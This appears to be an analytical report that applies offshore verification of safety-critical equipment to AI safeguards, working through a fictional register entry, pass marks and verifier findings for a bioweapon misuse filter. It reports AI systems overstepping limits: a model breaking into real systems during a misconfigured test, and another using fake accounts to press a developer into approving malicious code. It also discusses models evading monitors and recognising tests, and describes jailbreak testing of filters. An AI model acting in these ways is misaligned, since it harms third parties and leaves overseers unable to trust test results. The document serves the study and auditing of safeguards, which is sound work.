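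Independent third parties would vet the developer's test methods and run their own tests. The developer would monitor both kinds of indicator during training and after release, and keep a register of each risk, who is responsible for it, its indicators and the state of its safeguards.

The weakest step is inferring the probability of real damage from a test score, which Campos and colleagues concede is hard with current methods. One alternative, as with very rare failures offshore, is to specify a supporting test instead. A developer that cannot defend a damage probability of "below 1% per year" could still commit to a maximum number of jailbroken interactions per month, and an outsider could check the count.

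### Safety cases and the people who review them

The safety case is the offshore idea most widely adopted in AI, although AI researchers mostly took it from other industries. Two papers in 2024 laid the groundwork. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons to believe a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control), or may simply not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). For AI, deference would mean relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

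Of these, only a control argument rests directly on safeguards that someone could list and test. A developer that argues its model is too weak to do serious harm does not need such a list. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to make that argument and later ones to abandon it as models became more capable. The change seems to have begun for biological weapons, since Anthropic now runs classifiers to stop its models from helping with them.

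Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer define the whole system, including the people and software around the models, and state the outcomes it must not cause. After justifying its assumptions about the setting, the developer divides the system into subsystems and examines the harm each could do alone, then the harm they could do together. One of their examples of a subsystem is an AI agent together with the classifier that monitors its output. Offshore duty holders similarly decide whether a safety-critical element is the riser valve alone or includes the actuator that moves it.

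The safety case that Buhl and colleagues propose has four parts: the conditions under which the case holds, the objectives, the arguments and the evidence. A sample objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. They say the case must be about outcomes, so showing that the developer followed a standard or used the latest test methods would not be enough. The developer is therefore free to choose its methods, which makes sense while the technology is changing quickly, but no particular safeguard has to appear in the document.

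Both papers propose a role for third parties. Buhl and colleagues suggest that they could supply evidence, help the reviewer with specific questions (by repeating a test, for example), or review the entire safety case. They see this as a goal and would not delay safety cases until it is possible. Clymer and colleagues want a larger role, in which third-party experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that a regulator can weigh it against the developer's safety case. They also want auditors to keep investigating after release, and the certification to be revoked if new evidence undermines the safety case.

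Buhl and colleagues also treat a safety case as a document that the developer keeps updating. If the safety case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate after release. The assumed rate would work much like an offshore performance standard, with the developer taking the measurements.

These papers caught on. The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024 and has published sketches and templates, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineering specialists at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most of this work concentrates on the moment of release, when the developer argues that testing has found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering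 decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one step among many. They want evidence from before training until the system is withdrawn. Offshore verification already works this way, since the verifier comments on the list of elements before the design is complete.

Feakins and colleagues also reject two of the 2024 recommendations. They write that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' wish to turn safety-case arguments into "hard standards" where possible, arguing that such standards are rigid while a safety case should change with the system. Offshore practice suggests that hard standards can be less rigid than this implies. A 60-second closing time is a hard number, but the duty holder chose it for one installation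 and can revise it when conditions change. The offshore rules also let the verifier put an opposing view on record as a reservation, which takes far less effort than a second safety case.

### How sure can an auditor be?

The proposals so far concentrate on what the developer should write down, while Brundage and colleagues address how much confidence an outsider can have after checking it. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit by what the auditors see, what they do with it and how long the audit lasts. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

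| Level | Added access | Main methods | Duration | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with its filters on or off; written statements and some internal information | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
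| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; incident records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the one in use; comparing decisions with policy | At least several months | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
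| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections | Checks on the hardware itself; several separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Continuous | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a company's policy and its paperwork. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves rather than on the company's statements, so they can detect sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. They could still miss an undisclosed training run. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception by a company with ample resources, and Brundage and colleagues modelled it on the verification of arms control treaties.

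They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain. The employee-like access that a METR team began receiving at Anthropic in October 2026 goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires.

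An offshore verifier does not fit neatly on this scale. The work lasts as long as the installation, unlike an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit, and the verifier can watch the duty holder's tests in person. But the verifier looks only at listed elements, has no general authority to examine the company's decisions, and is not set up to catch a determined fraud. Offshore verification depends on a precise standard to check against, whereas Brundage and colleagues' scale depends more on access. An auditor could reach the highest of its four levels even if the developer had never written a standard for each safeguard.

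Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a June 2026 article, calls for independent verification organisations, an idea Fathom has promoted for two years. The government would decide what outcomes count as safe, and licensed private bodies would test whether AI systems achieve them. A draft bill in Congress that month included a version of this proposal.

### The proposals against the four offshore questions

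| Proposal | Must the developer name its critical safeguards? | Must each have a measurable standard? | Does an outsider check against it? | Does the check continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore verification | Yes | Yes; the duty holder writes it | Yes | Yes, for the life of the installation |
| AI Security Institute | Yes, for misuse | Requirements, but not necessarily numbers | Third parties gather or assess evidence | Regular reassessment by the developer |
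| Campos and colleagues | Yes, under each risk in the register | Yes, but for the safeguards' combined effect | Third parties vet and run tests | Continuous monitoring by the developer |
| Buhl and colleagues | Only if the argument relies on them | Objectives for the whole system | A reviewer, preferably independent | Updates by the developer |
| Clymer and colleagues (2024) | Only if the argument relies on them | Hard standards where possible | A regulator or other evaluator, with a third-party risk case | Yes, possibly by outside auditors |
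| Brundage and colleagues | No fixed list | Company policies, regulations and industry practice serve as the standard | Yes | Partly at AAL-2, fully at AAL-3 and AAL-4 |
| Fathom | No | The government sets outcomes for the system | Yes, a licensed body | Yes, under the draft bill |

All of these proposals allow for an outside checker, so that no longer sets the offshore model apart. They differ much more over what the checker should hold the developer to. The two that ask for a list of safeguards leave continuing checks mostly to the developer, while those that keep an outsider involved after release do not require a list. None has all four offshore features, but a combination would come close if it used the institute's list, applied Campos and colleagues' thresholds to each safeguard separately, and kept Clymer and colleagues' auditors on after release.

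The second column is the hardest to fill because a safeguard's developer may not know what failure rate would be acceptable. A number chosen for convenience can be worse than none if people trust it. Offshore duty holders can at least draw on thousands of past test results.

Who writes the standard also affects what a passing result means. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own framework, from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A company can easily comply with an undemanding framework. When the paper came out, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews. An offshore verifier does some of both, comparing each element with its standard and commenting on whether the list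 and the scheme are right.

### Which industries do the proposals draw on?

The proposers did not draw the parallels with riser valves themselves. Campos and colleagues take their methods from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Clymer and colleagues borrow a table for rating risks from aviation, guidelines for assessing safety cases from nuclear regulation, and a model of expert deliberation from the US drug regulator. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on critical systems such as aircraft flight control. The AI Security Institute based its principles on its experience of testing the safeguards of frontier models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

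Brundage and colleagues look at the widest range of fields: food supply, consumer products, company accounts, penetration testing (in which a firm pays specialists to break into its computers), and safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They do not look at offshore verification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a wider literature and finds that it draws on much the same fields, with pharmaceuticals added.

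Work on AI safety cases mentions offshore installations only in passing. Buhl and colleagues list them among the industries where a regulator must approve a safety case before operations start, and Feakins and colleagues briefly mention the 1992 offshore safety case regulations. No AI proposal appears to discuss the verifier, the list of safety-critical elements or the verification scheme. AI researchers have therefore adopted the safety case, which Cullen recommended, without the system of checks that British regulators later added to it. The omission may reflect which sources they happened to read. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence, and a reader who came to the subject that way would have had little reason to look up offshore safety rules.

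### Auditing the company or auditing the list

Brundage and colleagues would probably object to basing an audit mainly on a list of safeguards. They want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important unit, because auditors can be right about what they examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine only the best-behaved system. A developer usually has many others, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The configuration an auditor examines may also soon change, since a company can loosen a filter or add a tool without altering the model itself. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. And a company may protect its public service well but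 its stored models badly, so that a thief can run a stolen model without any of the safeguards. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues propose studying three things together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes decisions. The last helps an auditor judge how far to trust everything else. If interviews reveal a habit of cutting corners, the auditor has reason to recheck even good test results. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors easily drift towards whatever is easiest to assess. This is a serious objection to a list of critical safeguards, which is designed to be easy to assess. The loss of the rig *Interocean 2* exposed the same weakness offshore.

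Fathom argues that verifiers should examine the models themselves, with their own tools, and not merely confirm that developers are doing what they claim. Otherwise, it says, the result is an audit of paperwork. This objection applies only partly to offshore verification, since the verifier does not work from records alone.

A list of critical safeguards is useful because it makes claims specific enough to be shown wrong. Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, which leaves outsiders little to assess before a risk arrives. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from an unjustified weakening. A dated list with a standard for each entry would at least make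 such changes visible, because a company that lowered a filter's required success rate from 99% to 95%, for example, would have to do so in writing.

A well-written entry can also prevent some abstraction errors. Suppose Anthropic's list had said that its bioweapon classifiers must run on every conversation with every covered model, including conversations with contractors. Anyone with the logs could then have found that Anthropic was failing this requirement, because the classifiers were missing from contractor conversations until April 2026. A vaguer entry, such as "We use classifiers to prevent biological misuse," would not have revealed the gap because it would have remained true throughout. An entry can also name the model versions it covers and the changes that require a new check, which addresses much of the problem of neglected systems and changing configurations.

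A verifier who checks only the entries on a list will not discover what its author left off, such as a secret training run or an unprotected research server. Someone with a view of the whole company has to ask whether the list is complete. Brundage and colleagues' broader audit is better suited to that question, and at AAL-2 the auditors would also verify most or all of any safety case the company provides. But if the safety case contains few precise claims, the auditors will mainly form general impressions, even after months of access.

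This suggests that a company audit should start from the list and that the auditor should be free to go beyond it. A developer could also write a list now and have an outsider check a few entries for far less than the cost of AAL-3, a level that Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult to reach when they wrote. The auditor might well find first that an important safeguard is missing from the list. Offshore, such an objection would be recorded as a reservation.

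## What would the offshore method look like for one AI safeguard?

Suppose a developer offers a powerful model to the public and relies on a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. The example below applies the offshore steps to that filter. The developer, its documents and its pass marks are fictional, but the figures for real filters come from companies that run them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic tested alongside live traffic in December 2025. The first stage scores the model's internal activity as it writes an answer, which takes little compute. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a second stage, where a separate AI model scores the conversation. The filter uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology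 monitor that also has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model compares them with a list of prohibited kinds of help.

### Translating the documents

Each offshore document needs an AI counterpart. No AI proposal appears to pair them this way, so the pairings are part of the illustration.

| Offshore document | Counterpart for the filter | Nearest thing that exists now |
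|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Argument that the model is safe enough to offer, given its safeguards | Risk reports and system cards |
| Record of safety-critical elements | Register of critical safeguards | Descriptions of safeguards in system cards |
| Performance standard | Pass marks for each safeguard | Published test results, often without a pass mark |
| Duty holder's test and maintenance records | The developer's test results, with logs of outages, bypasses and changes | Internal records, which companies publish in part |
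| Verification scheme | Written plan of what the verifier checks, how and how often | Separate agreements with each outside evaluator |
| Verifier's report | Findings and recommended remedies | Reviews by METR and others |
| Reservation | Objection to the register or the plan, kept on file | An outside reviewer's published disagreement |

The first pairing is the closest. Anthropic's risk report covers chemical and biological threats one at a time, describes the measures against each, and lists what has changed since the previous report. OpenAI's documents partly match the records in the fourth row. Its system card summarizes an internal "Safeguards Report", which contains details that might help attackers. The company's leaders used that internal report in deciding to release the model.

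### The hazard and the register entry

The developer starts by describing the accident it wants to prevent. "Someone uses the model to make a biological weapon" doesn't specify how much help would count. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. The fictional developer might therefore write: "A person with basic laboratory training gets enough help over many conversations to produce and release a dangerous pathogen they could not have produced alone."

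On the offshore scale, the severity is 5. The likelihood grades are less useful because they are based on past incidents, and an attack of this kind may have no precedent, so the developer would have to rely on tests of what the model can do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) takes that approach, citing assessments that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

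The entry in the register might read:

> Safeguard B-1, the biological misuse filter, stops the model from giving prohibited help with biological weapons. It includes both classifiers, the rules that define prohibited help, the score thresholds, the code that sends traffic to the classifiers and stops an answer, and every setting that can turn them off. It runs on all routes to the model, which are the public app, the API, contractor platforms and staff tools. Customers on the approved research list are exempt.

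The settings and routes belong in the entry because the classifiers themselves did not break down in the Anthropic incident. According to The Next Web, a flag meant only for internal use turned off blocking on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A register that listed only the classifiers would have omitted the part that failed, much as an offshore list might include a shutdown valve but omit its actuator.

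It is also hard for a developer to list every route to its own model. In its first risk report, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Verification that safety-critical elements are suitable and effective* (2020), a regulator's guide to a similar regime, tells verifiers to check that the operator has missed no obvious hazard and that the list of elements is adequate. For the filter, a verifier could ask the developer's engineers to list every system that can send the model a request, then compare their list with the register.

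### A standard that the filter could fail

The developer then writes the performance standard under the usual offshore headings, except that survivability here means the safeguard's ability to withstand attack. The middle column gives examples of wording to avoid.

| Heading | Generic wording | Measurable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Prevents harmful biological outputs | Stops prohibited help before it reaches the user; wrongly stops at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations |
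| Availability | Operates at all times | Scores every exchange on every listed route; if the filter gives no score, the model gives no answer |
| Reliability | Highly effective | Misses fewer than 1% of requests in the most serious category, in a fresh set of tests every month |
| Survival under attack | Robust to jailbreaks | In 1,500 hours of attempts by skilled testers, no single method gets detailed answers to all eight test questions |
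| Dependence | Part of a layered defence | Relies on account bans, customer vetting and protection against model theft; the developer retests the filter when any of these changes, or when the model does |

In Safety Solutions' *Lessons Learned from Verifying Safety-Critical Elements (SCEs)*, a consultant who verifies SCEs in Australia and New Zealand reports that standards vary widely between companies, even for similar equipment. The better standards have objective pass/fail criteria, like those in the right-hand column.

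Generic wording is a particular problem when a developer loosens a filter, as Anthropic did in August 2026. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked nearly all biology questions, so users who asked about a lab result could be switched to a weaker model. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and cut these switches by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. Under the measurable standard, Anthropic would also have had to report the share of prohibited requests that the filter missed before and after the change.

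The 1% limit on misses means little until the developer defines which requests count. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The previous model had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Across that whole set, Astra's miss rate would be 17.1%, far above the limit. But SecureBio had noted that the answers the earlier model did give varied considerably in risk. In OpenAI's own tests, which covered the model's trained refusals without the monitor, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97% of dual-use ones. The fictional standard therefore applies the limit to the most serious category, which the developer would need to define in writing before the tests begin.

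Survival is naturally measured in time. The example offshore standard that Wang and colleagues give for a temporary refuge requires it to last at least one hour in an accident. For a filter, survival could be measured in hours of skilled attack. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe, looking for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No method worked on all eight. One, which took 30 hours to discover, worked on more than five. The filter would pass the fictional standard, but it would have failed on this evidence if the developer had set the limit at five questions.

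The result also depends on who attacks the safeguard. In the main tests of an earlier version, outside testers working for rewards found no method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside that programme later did so with substantial effort and automated tools. "Skilled testers" in the table is therefore too vague, and a verifier should ask the developer to specify the testers' experience, tools and knowledge of the filter.

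Under the last heading, offshore verifiers usually have little to do. Wang and colleagues say that the links between elements need a review only if they change. AI models change far more often than platforms do, sometimes while their safeguards stay the same. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. An unchanged filter can still perform differently on a new model if it reads the model's internal activity. OpenAI trains filters of that type separately for each model because the patterns differ. The fictional developer would therefore have to retest its filter on each new model, even if the filter hadn't changed.

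The heading should also cover whether the safeguards make the same mistakes. If a filter and the model's refusals each miss 10% of prohibited requests, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same requests. OpenAI trains the two separately for this reason. A verifier could test both on the same requests to measure how much their misses overlap.

### How many trials are enough?

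Suppose testers send the filter 300 prohibited requests and it stops every one. Its true miss rate is probably not zero, but the result does put a limit on how high the rate could plausibly be. If the filter misses a share p of such requests, the chance that it stops all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

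(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials and no misses, the bound is 3/300, which supports a claim of "below 1%". A claim of "below 0.01%" requires 30,000 trials with no misses. If the filter misses one request, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer would need about 475 trials to support the 1% claim.

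The formula assumes that the trials are independent. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, testers attacked the filter about 198,000 times and found one serious weakness. Treating those attempts as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.0024% per attempt, which would be misleading because each tester learns from earlier attempts and anyone who finds a method that works can use it again. The same problem can affect a fixed set of tests. If 300 requests consist of 30 variations on each of ten methods, and the filter treats all variations of a method alike, the developer has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% even if the filter passes all of them.

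The trials must also represent real use. If 5% of real attempts use a method absent from the test set, and the filter misses all of them, its true miss rate is at least 5%, even if it has passed 30,000 trials. Nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers, and those attackers will adapt to the filter. A careful developer would therefore claim only that the filter misses fewer than 1% of requests "of the kinds in the test set", and would list those kinds.

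The other half of the function entry, the limit on wrongly stopped conversations, is much easier to test because a developer can sample real conversations at random. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic filter that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. If we treat those 19 as a simple count, the true figure is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%, so that filter would clearly fail the 0.1% limit. The newer filter flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic and would pass.

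OpenAI used a related method before releasing GPT-5.5. It took conversations that broadly represented recent use, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final answer to each. Such a sample shows how a new system will respond to ordinary users before it is released. It would contain too few biological attacks to give a good estimate of how often a safeguard misses them.

### The developer's tests and the verifier's checks

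For the filter, assurance means the developer's staff run the monthly tests, repeat known attacks after every change, hire people to look for new attacks, and record each outage.

Early on, the verifier would check whether the developer tested the version that the public is using. The verifier can compare digital fingerprints (short codes that change if anything in a file changes) of the classifiers, rules and thresholds in the test record with those in the live service. A fingerprint of the model alone would not be enough, since Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical models but Fable 5 has broader filters (rud.is, 2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the UK's AI Security Institute from verifying that the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards worked. OpenAI had updated the safeguards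 after the institute's experts found a method that defeated them on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

The verifier also repeats some of the developer's tests. It might choose 300 at random from a record of 30,000 and run them again on the same version. If all 300 results match, the 3/n rule supports the claim that fewer than 1% of the recorded results are wrong. The rule works well here because the verifier can sample the record at random. The verifier should also add some requests of its own, since a filter may do better on tests its developer has already seen.

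Next, the verifier watches one test from beginning to end. The developer can set the filter to treat an agreed harmless phrase as prohibited, so the test doesn't need a dangerous request. The verifier types the phrase into an ordinary customer account, sees the filter stop the answer, and follows the alert until a member of staff decides what to do about the account. This shows whether the whole chain works and how long it takes, but not how accurately the filter distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. WorkSafe New Zealand insists that verifiers visit the site and look at the installed equipment, since photographs may be misleading or out of date. For software, the verifier uses the live service instead.

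Safety Solutions suggests that companies count failures, overdue maintenance, bypassed elements and real demands on the equipment, and all four have obvious equivalents for a filter. But the flag at Anthropic had turned off the logging as well as the blocking, so the filter's own logs would not have revealed the gap. For each route, a verifier should compare the number of exchanges the filter scored with an independent count of the exchanges the model handled, taken from billing or computing records.

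A random sample of all traffic would be a poor substitute. If contractors accounted for 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including even one of theirs.

For an offshore ventilation system, Wang and colleagues suggest that the verifier witness about a quarter of the tests each year. A fixed calendar suits equipment that wears out slowly, but Anthropic rewrote its biology filter within weeks of launching it, so a yearly check could easily apply to a filter that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The fictional scheme could combine the two, with a witnessed test every three months and a new check whenever the model, rules or thresholds change.

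### A finding and a reservation

Suppose that the model handled 40 million exchanges on the contractor platforms in March and the filter scored 39.4 million of them. Engineers trace the difference to a flag that someone set for a speed test and forgot to remove. The verifier writes:

> Finding 7. Safeguard B-1 failed on availability because the filter did not score 600,000 exchanges (1.5%) on the contractor route. We recommend removing the flag within 24 hours, searching the unscored exchanges for misuse within 14 days, and making such flags expire automatically within 30 days.

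Safety Solutions, a consultant, rejects the argument that a gap hardly matters if it is short, which it often hears offshore and on land. The developer might say the same of its month-long gap. The consultant argues that once a company has called a control critical, it should ask whether the remaining controls are enough to carry on safely, and who is watching them in the meantime. WorkSafe New Zealand says an operator may sometimes have to shut down temporarily when a verifier cannot confirm that an element is suitable. The fictional developer could close the contractor route until the filter is running again.

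Searching past conversations is practical even on a very large scale. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan every message people sent during its own gap. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A reservation concerns the register or the scheme itself. The fictional register exempts approved research customers from the filter, and real developers make similar exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic let some users work with models that its classifiers did not restrict, after staff had manually checked whether the organization was legitimate, followed the company's policies and kept its information secure. The verifier in the example therefore objects:

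> Reservation 2. The register omits customer vetting, although protection depends on it wherever the filter is off.

The developer refuses to add customer vetting to its register because vetting is a procedure and offshore lists leave procedures out. The verifier has the better argument, because offshore equipment still protects the crew from fire if a procedure fails, whereas an exempt customer who deceives the vetting staff faces no filter at all. The developer may still keep its register as it is, with the verifier's objection on file.

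METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which sets out the objection to Anthropic's evidence on automated research, is close to an offshore verifier's reservation. But METR published its review, whereas an offshore reservation goes into the duty holder's records, which the public generally cannot read.

### Which safeguards suit the format?

The offshore method is well suited to protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI encrypts stored versions of Astra, limits who can reach them and restricts outgoing network traffic. When it introduced stricter rules for internal work on Astra, it paused any work that did not yet comply. A verifier could compare the list of people with access against the list of people approved, or try to send out a large dummy file. The standard can also include a simple calculation.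 If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and no more than one gigabyte a day can leave, copying them out would take nearly three years.

Similarly, a standard for access controls might require the developer to recheck every exempt customer at least once a year, and a verifier could check this using a sample of files.

The method suits monitoring well for coverage and speed. According to rud.is, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour does not run on one of its APIs. Both gaps are easy to state and recheck later. It is harder to establish how much a monitor catches. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without detection, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Filters have the same strengths and weaknesses, since a verifier can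 be much more certain about where a filter runs than about how often it will miss something.

The format is least suited to a model's trained dispositions, the tendencies it acquires in training, such as refusing certain requests or staying within its instructions. A narrow disposition can have a pass mark, as OpenAI's figure of 99.8% for severe biological requests suggests. But a broad one, such as never pursuing its own aims, applies in every situation the model might encounter. Nobody has a list of those situations from which to draw a fair sample, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

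OpenAI ran Astra through more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks and found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with its predecessor. This result is evidence of improvement, but it does not establish how much misbehaviour would be acceptable. Six days after publishing the results, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not show reliability across settings.

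Dispositions are also harder to correct in isolation. Staff can replace a faulty filter or cancel a password without changing anything else, but they usually have to retrain the model to correct a disposition, which may change other behaviour that the verifier has already passed.

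## How do AI safeguards differ from valves and fire pumps?

Offshore verification depends on facts about machinery that engineers rarely need to state. Corrosion doesn't respond to inspections, a valve can't detect whether a shutdown signal is a test, and a pump that passes in March is nearly always unchanged in June. Duty holders also have decades of experience with how such equipment fails. These facts hold less well for AI safeguards, and some don't hold at all. Sometimes a verifier would only need different methods, but for some claims no check available today would be enough.

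### Attackers change their methods

Goff could estimate a failure rate of 1.2% per test for UK riser valves because the causes, such as faulty actuators and solenoids, stay much the same from year to year. Unlike a valve, a misuse filter faces people who want it to fail and who try something else when one method stops working. Its failure rate may be close to zero for months, jump to nearly 100% for anyone who knows a new jailbreak, and drop again once the developer fixes the weakness. The average over that period is therefore a poor predictor of the next month's rate.

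Engineers have usually treated accidents and attacks as separate subjects. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases developed in different fields, despite efforts to join them, and that the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise a safety engineer. A verifier of misuse filters would need training in both safety and security.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests misuse safeguards by attacking them. By December 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One measure is how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next,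 roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get around every system's safeguards in some way, and protection varied by company.

A 40-fold improvement would raise the time needed to break a filter from ten minutes to six hours and 40 minutes. That may deter someone acting on impulse, but only the first attacker has to spend the time. If that person posts the method online and 1,000 others use it, the time works out to 24 seconds each. Better tools, including newer AI models that can write the attacks, could also bring the time needed to break an unchanged filter back down to minutes.

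Regular attack exercises would reveal this, but skilled people are too expensive to hire after every change to a filter. Anthropic has tried to automate the work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. It set the goal partly in the hope of staying ahead of state-backed attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared the system's discoveries with those from bounties on its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

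An automated attacker can start work within minutes of a change, which no bounty can. But Anthropic built the attacker, chose the criterion and judged the result. Also, if a developer keeps training its filter against one automated attacker, the filter may end up resisting that attacker and few others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and protect those measures from gaming. To test a filter, auditors could keep a separate group of attackers whose methods the developer sees only after the test.

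The verifier could then report how much effort the filter withstood, who tried to break it and when. It could not confirm that the filter will stop 99% of attacks next year, because that depends on attacks that people have not yet invented.

### A model may recognise a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every check and still be dangerous in use.

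AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on its tests of models before their release. One of these models was Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's November model available only to vetted organisations. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

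The 96% figure shows that the question came up almost every time in that test. It does not show that the model's reasoning settled on being in a test, or that its behaviour changed. It also does not measure how often the question comes up in ordinary use. If it comes up just as often with real customers, Mythos 5.2's behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide.

Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring behaviour. Its investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from an automated audit. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should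 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may take liberties because it assumes nothing around it is real. In the four incidents that Anthropic traced through its transcripts, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. Tests with false premises can therefore be dangerous themselves.

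A later incident shows how hard it is to interpret a good result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation during AISI's hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being in a test. Offshore technicians can help a valve pass an inspection, but a valve that closes in 55 seconds cannot have done so because it detected the inspector.

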